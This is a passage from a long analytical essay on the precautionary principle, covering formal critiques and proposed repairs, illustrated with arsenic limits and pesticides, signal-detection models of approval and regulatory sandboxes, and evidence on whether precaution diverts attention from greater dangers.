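*On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* (Stefánsson 2018) gives a stronger version of the theorem that makes the source of the conflict easier to see. This version drops dominance and requires only that ordinary benefits can at least make up for some increase in fatal risk. Suppose regulators are comparing arsenic limits of 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 parts per billion, and each step up adds one percentage point to the chance of a catastrophe. They consider one point too small to require precaution, but four points enough. Each step also saves a lot of money, so they judge 20 at least as good as 10, 30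 at least as good as 20, and so on up to 50. It follows that 50 is at least as good as 10. But 50 is four points riskier than 10, so the precaution condition requires them to prefer 10.

Boyer-Kassem (2017), in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?*, accepts Peterson's logic but disputes his premises. He points out that the conditions compare outcomes, so they apply only when people know what the outcomes might be. Many defenders of the principle think precaution matters most under ignorance, when nobody has a full list of possible outcomes. The theorem doesn't cover those cases, but they include few of the decisions discussed here, since the regulators of arsenic and of the pesticide both know which harms they fear.

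He also argues that Peterson's precaution condition misrepresents the principle, because it compares options only by their most likely fatal outcome. In his example, a nuclear plant is leaking and a repair team can try one of two methods. The first would kill the team in a single scenario, which has a probability of 20 per cent. The second would kill them in any of five scenarios, each with a probability of about 10 per cent. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 10 is less than 20, even though that method would kill the team about half the time. Stefánsson answers that the condition should apply only where each option has one possible fatal outcome. If the principle leads to a contradiction even in those simple cases, adding more complicated ones does not remove the contradiction.

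Boyer-Kassem's best objection is to the trade-offs condition. Peterson himself describes the idea behind the principle as being that some outcomes are so bad that even an enormous benefit cannot justify risking them. Anyone who believes this already rejects the trade-offs condition, so their views are not contradictory.

Stewart (2024), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, shows that the contradiction requires few assumptions. His version allows for likelihoods and values that nobody can compare. Besides a precaution condition, it assumes only that, in at least one pair of options, one option is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe but still acceptable. A short argument shows that these two assumptions contradict each other. Defenders of the principle therefore cannot avoid the contradiction by saying that lives and money are incomparable. But the result also supports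 Boyer-Kassem, since a person who rejects every such trade-off is consistent.

Few people reject every technology that might cause a catastrophe. Stefánsson gives the example of research on artificial intelligence, which most people support for its medical and other benefits even if they have heard warnings of catastrophe. Peterson's theorem shows that such people cannot treat every large enough increase in catastrophic risk as decisive, but it does not show that they must give up precaution altogether.

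### Testing the repairs on arsenic

Arsenic is a good test for repairs to the principle because people may die under either limit.

The simplest repair is to require a minimum level of plausibility, which excludes fanciful threats. Sunstein already allows for a low minimum. Steel points out that raising it doesn't solve the problem, because the harm from a precaution may meet the higher minimum too. For example, researchers dispute both the deaths from low doses of arsenic and the deaths from lost income. The rule forbids both a strict and a loose arsenic limit if the standard of evidence is low enough to count both harms, and gives no guidance if the standard is high enough to exclude both. It helps regulators choose only if the standard happens to count one harm and exclude the other.

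Steel answers the objection by treating the principle as a template with three adjustable parts: how bad the harm must be, how good the evidence must be, and what precaution follows. He then requires the precaution to be proportionate, meaning both consistent and efficient. A precaution is consistent if the version of the principle used to justify it does not also recommend against it. Efficiency means that regulators should prefer the less costly of the precautions that pass this test.

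The version "restrict anything that may kill people" fails the consistency test because it justifies both adopting the stricter arsenic limit, to prevent arsenic deaths, and rejecting it, to prevent deaths from lost income. A version that covers only threats of more than 50 deaths a year passes, since the old limit may kill 100 people a year and the new one no more than about 30. Under this version, regulators should adopt the new limit or a cheaper measure that the same version justifies.

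This avoids paralysis, but the result depends heavily on setting the threshold at 50 deaths. At 20, the rule would again count against both limits, and at 150 it would apply to neither. The rule also ignores harms below the threshold, so at 50 it could support a measure that might prevent 60 deaths even if the measure would almost certainly cause 45. Steel could choose a different version for that case, but consistency and efficiency do not require him to.

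Steel's treatment of climate change raises the same difficulty. He argues that climate change could severely harm many millions of people, whereas an effective carbon tax would reduce world output by an estimated 1 to 3.5 per cent by 2050, which is not catastrophic. The tax therefore passes the consistency test. Neil Manson, reviewing Steel's *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, objects that Steel never explains what makes a harm catastrophic, or how to compare an economic catastrophe with a medical one. The climate example is easy because the two harms differ so much in severity. Manson also complains that Steel counts the same danger two or three times, since he wants caution in the science, in the choice of decision rule and in the rule itself.

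A threshold version of the principle sets a ceiling on catastrophic risk. If one option is above the ceiling and another below it, regulators must choose the one below. Otherwise they may weigh costs and benefits as usual. This rule would favour the stricter arsenic limit if the old limit were above the ceiling and the stricter one below it. Stefánsson shows that this version avoids circular rankings but has trouble with decisions made one at a time. Suppose the ceiling is a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe, and drinking water contains ten contaminants, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each contaminant is below the ceiling on its own, but together they carry a risk of 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 9.6 per cent, which is above it.

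Regulators could set a total allowance for catastrophic risk and subtract from it each time they approve a chemical. Stefánsson therefore overstates the problem in concluding that they would have to consider at the same time every chemical that anyone might ever propose, which is impossible. An allowance would be unfair to latecomers, because regulators might have to refuse a very useful chemical after using up the allowance on less useful ones. But it would at least stop small risks from piling up unnoticed.

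Lexical versions apply two tests in a fixed order and use the second only to choose between options that the first leaves open. In the version by Steel and the philosopher Paul Bartha, regulators first avoid catastrophe as far as they can and only then maximise expected value. If 100 deaths a year is a catastrophe and 30 is not, regulators choose the stricter arsenic limit without considering the cost. If neither is a catastrophe, precaution has no effect on the decision. The drawback is that even a slight reduction in catastrophic risk outweighs any amount of ordinary benefit.

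Stewart explores the opposite order. Regulators first discard any option that is not the best on at least one reasonable estimate of the probabilities. From the rest, they choose the option whose expected result is best on its most pessimistic estimate. Counting only deaths, the old arsenic limit results in between 6 and 100 deaths a year, and the new one in between 4 and 30. Each limit results in fewer deaths than the other on some combination of estimates, so both pass the first test. Regulators then choose the new limit, because its most pessimistic figure is 30 and the old one's is 100. A limit of 5 parts per billion that cost far more and saved almost no additional lives would fail the first test.

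This repair works better for arsenic than the others do because it doesn't require distinguishing catastrophe from ordinary harm. But when knowledge is very poor, almost every option is best on some estimate, so the first test excludes few options and the choice depends almost entirely on the worst case.

### Approval as signal detection

Kaivanto compares false alarms and missed dangers without a special rule for catastrophes. He uses signal detection theory, a statistical method for deciding whether noisy evidence indicates something real.

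Suppose tests give each product a danger score. Harmful products score higher on average, but some harmless products score higher than some harmful ones. The regulator picks a cutoff and restricts everything above it.

The best cutoff depends on how common harmful products are and on what each mistake costs. *F* and *M* are again the losses from a false alarm and a missed danger, but each now counts only the loss beyond that of the correct decision. The regulator should restrict a product when

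(probability of this score if harmful) / (probability of this score if harmless) > (probability of harmless / probability of harmful) × (*F* / *M*).

The probabilities on the right are the regulator's before seeing the score. The ratio *F*/*M* falls into one of three zones. If it is very small, the best cutoff is so low that almost no test result could clear the product, and the regulator should refuse it without waiting for more evidence. If the ratio is very large, almost no result could justify a restriction, and the regulator should permit the product at once. Between these extremes, the evidence can change the decision, and Kaivanto recommends waiting and monitoring. He compares the zones to red, green and amber traffic lights.

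The width of the middle zone depends on how well the tests separate harmful products from harmless ones. The figures in the table assume that a product is equally likely to be harmful or harmless, and that a regulator should stop waiting once the best cutoff would lead to the same decision for at least 99 per cent of harmless products and 99 per cent of harmful ones.

| Chance that a harmful product scores higher than a harmless one | How many times worse one mistake must be before the regulator decides at once |
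|---|---|
| 56% | 1.6 |
| 64% | 3.6 |
| 76% | 17 |
| 92% | 775 |

When the science is poor, even a fairly small difference between the losses justifies deciding immediately, because weak tests are not worth waiting for.

The model can also include the harm done by precautions, on which Sunstein bases his objection. Suppose the stricter arsenic limit causes 30 deaths a year whether or not low doses are dangerous, and the old limit causes 100 if they are. Restricting harmless arsenic then causes 30 needless deaths, while permitting harmful arsenic causes 100 − 30 = 70 more deaths than restricting it would, so the second mistake is about 2.3 times as bad. The regulator should adopt the stricter limit immediately if it has the poorest tests in the table, and wait for evidence if it has any of the others. If the stricter limit caused more deaths than arsenic did, the regulator should keep the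 old limit.

### A duty to permit, and trials under supervision

Since 2013 an industry group, the European Regulation and Innovation Forum, has promoted an "innovation principle", under which EU institutions should assess and address the effects of their proposals on innovation. Some critics see this as an attempt by lobbyists to neutralise precaution. Kaivanto defends a weak form of the innovation principle, in which uncertainty alone is no reason to delay a product when the expected loss from a false alarm is much greater than that from a missed danger. A regulator can follow both this principle and weak precaution, because they apply at opposite ends of the same scale and so never to the same product at once.

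The strong forms of the precautionary and innovation principles do conflict, because each treats one kind of loss as so important that no amount of the other could outweigh it. Kaivanto's example of a very strong innovation principle is a 2019 argument by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, an American think tank, that speculative concerns should not hold back the concrete benefits of AI.

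"Wait and monitor" leaves open whether anyone may use the product in the meantime. One answer is a regulatory sandbox, which typically lets a firm try its product on real customers for about six months while officials watch. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened the sandbox that made the term popular, for new financial services, and by 2024 there were 142 operating worldwide. Britain's medicines regulator set up another in 2024 for AI used as a medical device.

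Kaivanto argues that limits on the size and length of a trial keep the two losses close enough to stay in the middle zone. Limiting size alone may not do this, because it can reduce both losses by the same proportion. Suppose that approving the potato pesticide nationwide would cause a loss of 5,000 if it is harmful, and that refusing it would cause a loss of 100 if it is harmless. The ratio is 50 to 1, which is high enough for an immediate refusal even with tests that rank a harmful product above a harmless one 76 per cent of the time. A trial on a tenth of the farms reduces the losses to 500 and 10, but the ratio is still 50 to 1.

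Supervision and learning can change the ratio. If officials stop the trial at the first sign of trouble, the loss from a harmful pesticide might fall from 500 to 100. Refusing a trial of a harmless pesticide also means losing the chance to learn that it is harmless, which might raise the loss from 10 to 20. The ratio is then 5 to 1, which is in the middle zone. But stopping early limits the loss only when harms appear quickly. Officials would learn very little from a six-month trial on a few farms about tumours that take ten years to develop.

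The model also needs figures that interested parties will dispute, as Kaivanto admits. If people stop trusting the science altogether, the middle zone disappears for them. Those who think a missed danger is even slightly worse than a false alarm will then demand a ban, and those who think the opposite will demand approval. General-purpose AI models are the extreme case, because nobody can list their uses in advance.

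### The price of avoiding paralysis

The strong form fails if it applies to regulations as well as products. It can be defended as a legal presumption that certain products need testing before sale, provided that lawmakers have compared the likely deaths from delay with those from untested products and that regulators can make exceptions. It is then a policy for particular kinds of product rather than a general principle, and the case for it depends on how the two death estimates compare for each kind.

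The weak form of the principle avoids paralysis, but critics call it trivial because hardly anyone demands complete certainty before taking precautions. Kaivanto's model makes it more informative by specifying how unequal the losses from false alarms and missed dangers must be before a regulator should act, but this removes most of what distinguished precaution from cost-benefit analysis. Kaivanto describes the principle as a patch for a mismatch between science and policy. Scientists usually limit false alarms to 5 per cent, however harmful a missed danger would be, while governments have to consider the harm from both errors. He argues that nobody would need a precautionary principle if scientists and officials all weighted probabilities by the losses at stake.

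Steel's version and the rule that puts catastrophe first keep more of the original idea that some outcomes deserve special protection, but they require someone to decide which outcomes those are. The answer is fairly obvious for a threat to human survival. It is less obvious for arsenic, where Steel's version provides no guidance if the threshold for special protection is moved from 50 deaths a year to 150.

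## The argument that precaution diverts attention

A precautionary rule can be clear and still direct officials to the wrong danger. Toxicologists who spend six years on a new pesticide could instead be studying contaminated wells, or the older sprays that farmers already use. Some critics think that governments routinely make this mistake, and that the dangers they neglect kill more people than precaution saves. The argument depends on four premises, some much better supported than others.

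### Miller and Conko, and More

Henry Miller and Gregory Conko made the argument early and clearly in *The Perils of Precaution*, a 2001 article in the magazine *Policy Review*. Miller worked at the Hoover Institution, a research institute in California, and Conko at the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that campaigns for less regulation. They wrote that the precautionary principle "distracts consumers and policymakers from known, significant threats", and that scarce public health money and staff then go to smaller risks instead. In their view, regulators who apply the principle consider only the harm a technology might do and overlook that most technologies, such as blood transfusions and air bags, reduce other and often worse hazards.

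The philosopher Max More, in *The Proactionary Principle*, a statement he drafted after a conference in 2004, made distraction one of six faults. He wrote that the precautionary principle

- assumes the worst case;
- distracts attention from established threats to health, especially natural ones;
- treats regulation as though it never did harm;
- ignores the benefits of technology and favours nature over humanity;
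- puts the burden of proof on the wrong side;
- conflicts with the common law, which makes people liable for the harm they cause in proportion to how foreseeable it was.

More explained the second fault later, in *Perils, Part 5* (2010). Money, time and effort are limited, so whatever people spend on hypothetical threats they cannot spend on established ones. But in *Perils, Part 2* (2010) he called the weak form of the principle "entirely reasonable" when considered on its own, though he thought it offered little help in choosing what to do.

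His alternative is the Proactionary Principle, which starts from people's freedom to innovate and requires anyone who wants to restrict a technology to justify the restriction. A revised version, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), divides it into ten rules. One requires decision-makers to estimate the opportunities lost by giving up a technology, and another requires them to set a date for reconsidering each decision. Two others directly address how to divide effort between dangers. The rule of triage gives known and proven threats precedence over hypothetical ones, and the rule of symmetrical treatment requires officials to judge technological risks on the same basis as natural risks.

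Treating natural and man-made risks alike is the better rule. The biochemist Bruce Ames, whom More cites, showed that almost all the dangerous chemicals people take in are natural. They include aflatoxins, which occur in peanuts and are among the most carcinogenic substances known. A molecule has the same effect whether a plant or a factory made it, so a regulator with good data on both natural and synthetic chemicals has no reason to treat them differently. Defenders of precaution can accept this, and the European Commission's consistency condition is already similar. The rule gives less guidance when the data are unequal, as when a regulator compares peanuts, which people have eaten for centuries, with potatoes sprayed with a new pesticide, which nobody has eaten yet.

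Triage is much harder to defend. Suppose that one hazard certainly kills 10 people a year, that a new chemical has a 10 per cent chance of killing 1,000 a year, and that a government can afford to remove only one of them. The new chemical has an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, but triage would have the government remove the other hazard because it is proven. Doctors, by contrast, treat a suspected heart attack before a certain sprained wrist. More also wants decision-makers to choose the measure with the highest expected value by putting more certain threats before less certain ones, but in this example that rule leads them to the measure with the lower expected value.

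### Four complaints about precaution

Attention displacement occurs when concern or political effort devoted to one risk reduces the amount devoted to another. Critics of precaution often combine the complaint that it displaces attention with three others, which require different evidence.

| Complaint | Example from the pesticide case | What a critic has to show |
|---|---|---|
| Lost benefits | Beetles eat potatoes that the pesticide would have saved | The product works and is safe enough |
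| Countervailing risk | Farmers spray an older, more toxic chemical instead | The restriction leads people to do something more dangerous |
| Money spent badly | The study prevents one death, and the same sum spent on road safety would prevent ten | The cost of preventing a death in each case |
| Attention displacement | Officials busy with the pesticide ignore contaminated wells | With less concern about the pesticide, officials would have done more about the wells |

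The last complaint is the only one in which concern about one danger causes the neglect of another. A government that wastes money on a pesticide study and neglects the wells might have neglected them anyway.

Most of the critics' examples illustrate complaints other than diverted attention. After their sentence about distraction, Miller and Conko describe a countervailing risk in Peru, where officials stopped chlorinating much of the drinking water and cholera spread. Their example of genetically modified maize, which contains less of a fungal toxin than ordinary maize, illustrates a lost benefit. The deaths that regulation may cause by making people poorer are a separate harm.

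More's main example in *Perils, Part 4* (2010) is a traveller who reads about a plane crash and decides to drive, although flying in the United States is 22 times safer for the same distance. Fear misdirects his attention, but the harm comes from choosing a more dangerous substitute. He would be safer staying at home, even if he still thought only about plane crashes.

To show that attention displacement is a reason against precaution, a critic needs all of the following premises.

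1. Concern, political time and money for safety are limited, and different risks share them.
2. Precaution allots them by novelty and worst case instead of by expected harm.
3. The hazards that people neglect as a result are graver and easier to reduce.
4. Whatever precaution released would go to those hazards.

If only the first three claims are true, governments are dividing their effort badly, but dropping a precaution would not help anyone threatened by the neglected hazards.

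### Worry and attention

The psychologist Elke Weber popularised the idea that people have a "finite pool of worry", so worrying more about one risk makes them worry less about others. The Association for Psychological Science credits the term to Patricia Linville and Gregory Fischer, who described the effect in 1991. In *Experience-Based and Description-Based Perceptions of Long-Term Risk* (2006), Weber reports an experiment that she and two colleagues carried out with Argentine farmers. The farmers faced the same planting decisions in two scenarios, and in the second they also received a forecast of bad weather for the coming season. They rated their worries about politics, weather, the cost of supplies and crop prices from 0 to 10.

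The forecast made the farmers more worried about the weather and less worried about politics, although the political situation was the same. In both scenarios, farmers who worried more about politics tended to worry less about the climate, with correlations of −0.50 and −0.47. These results fit the hypothesis, but the farmers rated four worries side by side for a single imaginary season, which may have encouraged them to rank the worries against each other. The experiment also doesn't show how long the effect lasts.

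The COVID-19 pandemic provided a larger test because almost everyone suddenly had a new danger to worry about. Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, surveyed the same 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and June 2020. Respondents rated the seriousness of climate change on four measures, and three showed no significant change. The fourth, its seriousness for their own family, fell by 0.10 on a five-point scale. Respondents had also become very slightly more convinced that climate change was real. After three months of lockdown, 55 per cent thought climate change was the bigger threat to the world's future, and 33 per cent chose COVID-19.

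People did post less about climate change during the pandemic. Evensen and colleagues also analysed about 124 million British tweets, and the share containing the word "climate" fell from 0.145 per cent before the pandemic to 0.064 per cent from March to August 2020. In *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, Spisak, State and colleagues (2022) found that Facebook users in the United States shared 80 per cent less material about climate change as the virus spread in the spring of 2020. Sharing recovered briefly that autumn, during record wildfires.

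The British survey has two weaknesses as a test of worry. It measured people's beliefs about climate change, not their anxiety about it. Large climate protests also took place between the two surveys and may have offset some of the pandemic's effect.

Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023), in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, measured worry and attention separately in the United States, Italy and China. They found that as people worried more about COVID-19 and paid more attention to it, their attention to climate change fell but their worry about climate change did not. An earlier presentation of the research, *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* (Sisco, Constantino and colleagues, 2020), describes data from about 20,000 survey responses, 17.6 million tweets and 82,000 news articles, with daily records from six cities.

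The supplement to *A Finite Pool of Worry or a Finite Pool of Attention?* reports that, across 15,271 responses from the six cities, people worried more about climate change and thought about it less when there were more COVID-19 cases, though both effects were tiny. In a separate survey of 5,059 Americans, each extra point of worry about COVID-19 went with about half a point more worry about climate change, after allowing for party, ideology, age and income. Temperament probably explains some of this, since anxious people worry about many things, but it cannot explain all of it, because people who became more worried about COVID-19 also tended to report more worry about climate change.

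The political scientist Oleg Smirnov and his co-author Pei-Hsun Hsieh, however, found fewer tweets about climate change when COVID-19 cases and deaths were higher. Those tweets also contained less fear and anger, according to Stony Brook Medicine's *Study Shows Pandemic Led to Less Public Concern About Climate Change*. Smirnov and Hsieh take this as support for a finite pool of worry. Surveys are better evidence of how worried people are, because a tweet records only what someone chose to write about that day.

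Support for policies may be easier to displace than worry is. *Beyond the finite pool of worry* (Błaszczyk and Dyczek, 2025) describes an experiment in which Europeans gave less support to climate policies after reading messages that mentioned COVID-19 or Russian military aggression than after reading messages about climate alone. Another experiment, in Germany, found no such effect from the war in Ukraine. Sisco and colleagues found that people more worried about COVID-19 were more likely to support climate policies in all three countries they studied.

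Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023. Just over half said that the war had changed their lives completely, and 49 per cent were rather or very worried that they would personally experience bad weather linked to climate change within three years. There was no matching survey from before the war, so worry may have fallen. But the result suggests that one great danger does not use up people's capacity for worry, since about half of the respondents were still worried about such weather while their country was under invasion.

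### News, polls and budgets

Political scientists and communication researchers had studied competition for attention long before the pandemic. Zhu (1992), in *Issue Competition and Attention Distraction*, argued that public issues compete in a zero-sum game, in which one can gain attention only if another loses it. A network news broadcast in the United States had about 22 minutes for 12 to 15 stories, and the front page of *The New York Times* had room for about eight. Survey respondents named no more than four or five important issues on average, even when they could name as many as they liked.

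Zhu tested the theory on the American budget deficit, the Gulf War and the recession over 48 weeks from June 1990. He counted stories on the front page of *The New York Times* and on three networks' evening news, and compared them with 16 polls on what people considered the country's most important problem. News about the war drew public concern away from the deficit, and vice versa. But coverage of either one increased concern about the recession, probably because reporters often discussed how the war and the deficit would affect the economy.

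Zhu counts four of the six relationships between the issues as competitive, which is generous because only two of those four were statistically significant. The other two pointed in the predicted direction but could have been chance, and the remaining two of the six significantly contradicted the theory. His measure also favours a zero-sum result, because poll respondents were asked to name the most important problem, so the issues had to compete for answers. For most weeks, he had to estimate public opinion from polls taken before and after. The three issues made up only about 40 per cent of poll answers, yet he assumed that any concern one issue gained came from the other two.

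Still, his finding about the recession resembles one from the pandemic. Sisco and colleagues found that as people gave more attention to COVID-19, they gave less to climate change and terrorism but more to the economy and unemployment. People seem to shift attention from one danger to another mainly when they see no connection between the two. A scare about a new pesticide might therefore draw attention away from road deaths while increasing attention to older pesticides.

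Worry and news coverage matter to the diversion argument only if they affect what governments do. Zhu treats the budget as the final measure of a government's priorities, but he did not test whether budgets follow the same pattern. Limits on time and money are clearest inside a single office, where a toxicologist testing the new pesticide cannot spend the same hours testing well water. The trade-off is less direct between ministries, because money for pesticide safety also competes with pensions, schools and tax cuts. The first premise is therefore well supported for public attention and for the staff of one agency, but most of the evidence on public worry is against it.

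### Dread and novelty

The second premise draws on research into what makes a hazard frightening. The psychologist Paul Slovic and his colleagues asked people to rate hazards on characteristics such as how new they were and whether those exposed could control them. The 1987 version, which Weber reproduces, covered 81 hazards and 15 characteristics. Slovic used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few dimensions that explain many related ratings, and found two such dimensions.

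He called one dimension dread risk. Hazards score high on it when people feel they have no control over their exposure and the consequences could be catastrophic, as with nuclear fallout, reactor accidents and nerve gas. The other dimension, unknown risk, is higher for hazards that are new, poorly understood or hard to detect. Chemicals, radiation and DNA technology score high because they might harm people without their noticing, or have effects that haven't had time to appear. Researchers have found the same two dimensions in several countries.

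Miller and Conko rely on such research when they say that people overestimate risks such as traces of pesticide in food and underestimate familiar ones such as chainsaws and motorcycles. Slovic's dimensions describe how people see hazards but do not by themselves show that people are wrong. A hazard that might kill 10,000 people in one day can overwhelm hospitals in a way that 10,000 separate accidents do not. People may also reasonably object more to a risk imposed on them than to one they choose.

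The same psychology can also make people too calm about a possible catastrophe. Weber's paper suggests that global warming causes little dread if people think of it as a gradual change in familiar weather, because it then seems well understood and controllable. In that case, a precautionary rule would correct their bias by making officials consider a danger that worries voters too little.

The argument also requires public fear to affect official decisions, which Miller and Conko explain through regulators' incentives. They quote Alexander Schmidt, a former head of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), who said that Congress had never investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug but had held more hearings about approvals than he could count. An official who misses a danger may lose their career, but few people hear about a useful drug kept off the market by a false alarm. AIDS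 drugs were an exception because patients' groups publicised the delays.

This is a good explanation of why drug regulators may be too cautious, but the cause is how Congress and the press assign blame. American law does not use the term "precautionary principle". Officials would face the same pressure even if nobody had written down the principle, although they can cite it as a respectable defence when critics complain about delay.

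Crop regulation provides better evidence for the second premise. Since the 1950s, plant breeders have exposed seeds to radiation or toxic chemicals to cause random mutations, then kept the few useful plants. Miller and Conko report that growers had received about 1,400 such varieties by 2001, without formal regulation before sale. Several, including two kinds of squash and one of potato, contained dangerous levels of natural toxins and had to come off the market. Crops modified by inserting a known gene went through long and costly tests, even when the resulting plant was very similar. In the United States, the rules made field trials of these crops 10 to 20 times as expensive.

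Regulators in this case responded more to the novelty of the method than to the risk of the plant. But the case is a weak example of precaution diverting attention from other risks, because Miller and Conko think the older methods also pose minimal risk. They want officials to relax the rules for the new crops, and they do not say that anyone was seriously harmed because officials were too busy to examine older crops.

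Regulators also have good reasons to give new hazards some priority. They can stop a product more cheaply before it spreads, as the history of PCBs shows, and they are likely to learn more from the first study of a new chemical than from the hundredth study of an old one. A government that always worked on the hazard with the highest expected harm on current evidence would keep studying old dangers and discover new ones only after people had been exposed.

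The second premise is also too simple because the Rio, Wingspread and European Commission versions of the precautionary principle contain no rule for dividing effort between dangers. They set out when officials may or must act against a particular danger. Which dangers officials consider depends on other things, often a newspaper story, a lawsuit or a campaign. The principle therefore allows officials to give priority to dangers that are new or dreaded, but does not require them to.

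### Ranking dangers without agreed probabilities

The third premise compares neglected hazards with those that receive attention. The comparison is simple when both have reliable statistics. As More points out, commercial plane crashes in the United States killed fewer people in 60 years than car crashes kill in any three months. But even these totals don't show where the next dollar should go. Flying is safe partly because airlines and governments have spent decades studying crashes, so the low death toll is not a reason to stop studying them.

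Comparing two dangers is much harder when experts disagree about how likely one of them is. Suppose that a known hazard kills 1,000 people a year, and that a new one would kill 50,000 a year if it turned out to be real. The expected tolls are equal if the new hazard has a 2 per cent chance of being real. If some experts put that chance at 0.1 per cent and others at 10 per cent, their estimates of its expected toll will be 50 and 5,000 deaths a year, and they will disagree about which hazard the government is neglecting.

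How easily a government can reduce each hazard may matter even more. Another $10 million might reduce deaths from the known hazard by 1 per cent, saving 10 lives a year, or halve the harm from the new hazard, saving 25,000 lives a year if that hazard is real. Spending on the new hazard would then be the better choice whenever the probability that it is real exceeds 0.04 per cent, so even the more sceptical experts should favour it. But if nobody knows how to make the new hazard less dangerous, the money may achieve nothing, however large the possible death toll.

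Under More's proposal, disinterested experts would make these estimates through an open procedure, with review panels and people assigned to argue the other side. Miller and Conko want officials to discount the public's errors, even when the resulting decisions are unpopular. Both proposals would probably be better than ranking hazards by newspaper coverage, but neither produces a probability where the evidence does not support one.

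Experts also have biases. Weber reports that familiarity lowers people's sense of risk, and that this is one reason technical experts consider nuclear power much safer than the public does. Their ease with a technology is not in itself evidence that it is safe, though they may well be right about nuclear power. Values also affect how people rank risks. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky argued that each culture selects some dangers for attention and ignores others. Groups that favour hierarchy tend to see industrial technology as an opportunity, while more egalitarian groups tend to see it as a threat.

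More's triage rule avoids the difficulty by placing every hypothetical danger below every proven one, which makes the third premise true by definition. In a 2006 talk, More criticised the computer scientist Bill Joy, who feared that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could make humans an endangered species and wanted to limit research into them. More made the strong objection that enforcing such limits would require frightening powers of surveillance. He would not have needed this objection under the triage rule, which would have put Joy's fear at the bottom of the list because it was unproven, without anyone asking how likely it was or how many people would die.

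The third premise therefore needs a separate argument for each pair of hazards. It is most convincing when the new danger is limited, as with the potato pesticide, and a cheap, proven remedy for an old danger lacks funds. The premise is hardest to defend when the new danger might be catastrophic, efforts against the known one already have a large budget, and many remedies for it have failed.

### Where the effort would go

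Suppose a precautionary programme costs $100 million a year and prevents five deaths, while preventing a death from a neglected hazard would cost $2 million. If the government cancelled the programme and spent all the money on the neglected hazard, it would prevent 50 deaths instead of five. Spending more than 10 per cent of the money this way would be enough to save more lives than the programme did.

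If a precaution costs *R* and prevents *L* deaths, and preventing one death from the neglected hazard costs *k*, the share of the precaution's budget that must go to the neglected hazard to prevent as many deaths is *L* × *k* / *R*. Critics have a strong case when this share is small, because cancelling the precaution could then be worthwhile even if most of the savings went elsewhere.

However, companies bear much of the cost of precaution. If a pesticide maker no longer has to pay for a six-year study, it can lower its prices, pay its shareholders or develop another pesticide, but it is unlikely to spend the money on cleaning up village wells. In the example, if companies bear $90 million of the cost, the government can redirect only $10 million, and it would have to spend all of that on the neglected hazard just to prevent the same five deaths. Lower prices and new products may be good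 reasons to end the study, but they belong to the argument about lost benefits.

Public money is also hard to move. Legislatures usually give each agency a budget and a list of duties, so a pesticide office with a surplus cannot simply spend it on road barriers. Staff have specialised skills too. A toxicologist can switch from a new pesticide to an old one in a few weeks, but would be little use to a malaria programme without retraining. Redirection is most plausible within one agency, between hazards that need the same equipment and expertise. For example, a drug regulator that simplifies the review of low-risk medicines can assign the same reviewers to riskier ones.

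Public attention is easier to free up but harder to direct. When a news outlet drops one story, its editors can replace it with a story on any subject. If, as the second premise holds, people allot concern by novelty and dread, then concern freed from one new and dreaded hazard will probably go to the next one, not to familiar killers such as car crashes. Miller and Conko describe this pattern when they complain that activists who have raised one frightening possibility soon move on to another. Their account of why people misjudge risks therefore makes it less likely that dropping a precaution would correct the error.

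Researchers could test the fourth premise by tracking budgets and staff before and after a government adopts or abandons a precaution. Miller and Conko offer no case in which a government dropped a precaution and spent the savings on a greater danger. The premise may still be true in particular agencies, but critics who apply it to government as a whole are assuming a transfer of resources they have not shown.

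### Alarms that help against other dangers

One danger can also lead people to do more about others. Sisco and colleagues concluded in their 2020 presentation that "worry begets worry" and suggested that a crisis such as COVID-19 might be a good time to introduce climate policies. Zhu mentions research which found that AIDS, cancer and sexually transmitted diseases either did not affect one another's news coverage or gained coverage together.

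Funding may depend partly on what people worry about. *Credible Threat*, a survey study of how people perceived pandemic coronavirus and climate change, found that those who saw either risk as more threatening were more likely to support public spending on research into it, after allowing for politics and several other influences. If worry about one danger does not reduce worry about another, support for spending on both can rise together. But a finance minister has to decide which programme should lose money, a choice that survey respondents can avoid.

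The equipment and skills that a government acquires may also remain useful after the original alarm has passed. A laboratory built to test drinking water for the new pesticide can also test for old ones, and a cancer registry can reveal harm from causes that nobody suspected when it began. This adds to resilience, a society's ability to withstand and recover from harm of any kind. The benefit depends on which precaution the government chooses, because monitoring, laboratories and trained inspectors help against many dangers, while a ban on one molecule protects people only from that molecule.

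People may also relax after taking one precaution, which Weber calls single-action bias. In one study she cites, radiologists who found one abnormality on an X-ray often stopped looking and missed others. Farmers who could store grain on their farms were less likely to use irrigation or buy crop insurance, with correlations of −0.52 and −0.47. The farmers may have been sensible, since someone with a full grain store has less need of insurance. But the radiologists' mistake shows how one visible response can make people feel they have dealt with a problem. A government that has banned a frightening pesticide could lose interest in the wider system of pesticide control, even though the ban gave it a reason to look more closely.

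### An argument against any regulation

Someone who wants no regulation can use the diversion argument against each proposal in turn, because there is nearly always a greater danger somewhere. Pesticide makers can point to road deaths, car makers to heart disease, and food companies to smoking. If a greater danger were enough reason to stop work on a smaller one, governments would work only on the greatest danger. A sensible government spends on several hazards at once and moves money between them until another dollar would do about as much good in any of them.

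Miller and Conko accuse some environmental activists of caring less about safety than about opposing business and technology. Their opponents can similarly accuse them of caring less about safety than about defending free research and markets, because *The Perils of Precaution* ends with that defence rather than with a plan for reducing the graver threats from which it says precaution diverts attention. More's rules commit him to acting against known threats, but they also place the burden of proof on anyone who proposes to restrict a technology, and many known threats, including cars and older pesticides, are technologies.

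None of this refutes the argument, since people with an interest in a conclusion can still be right about it. But when a company or a think tank tells officials that a precaution is a distraction, the officials can ask which danger it has in mind, what a good programme against that danger would cost, and whether it would support paying for one. If a pesticide company answers with a costed plan for cleaning up the wells, officials can choose between two ways of protecting people. If it has no such plan, they still have to consider its evidence that the pesticide is safe and useful, but they have no reason to think that approving the pesticide would help the people who drink from the wells.

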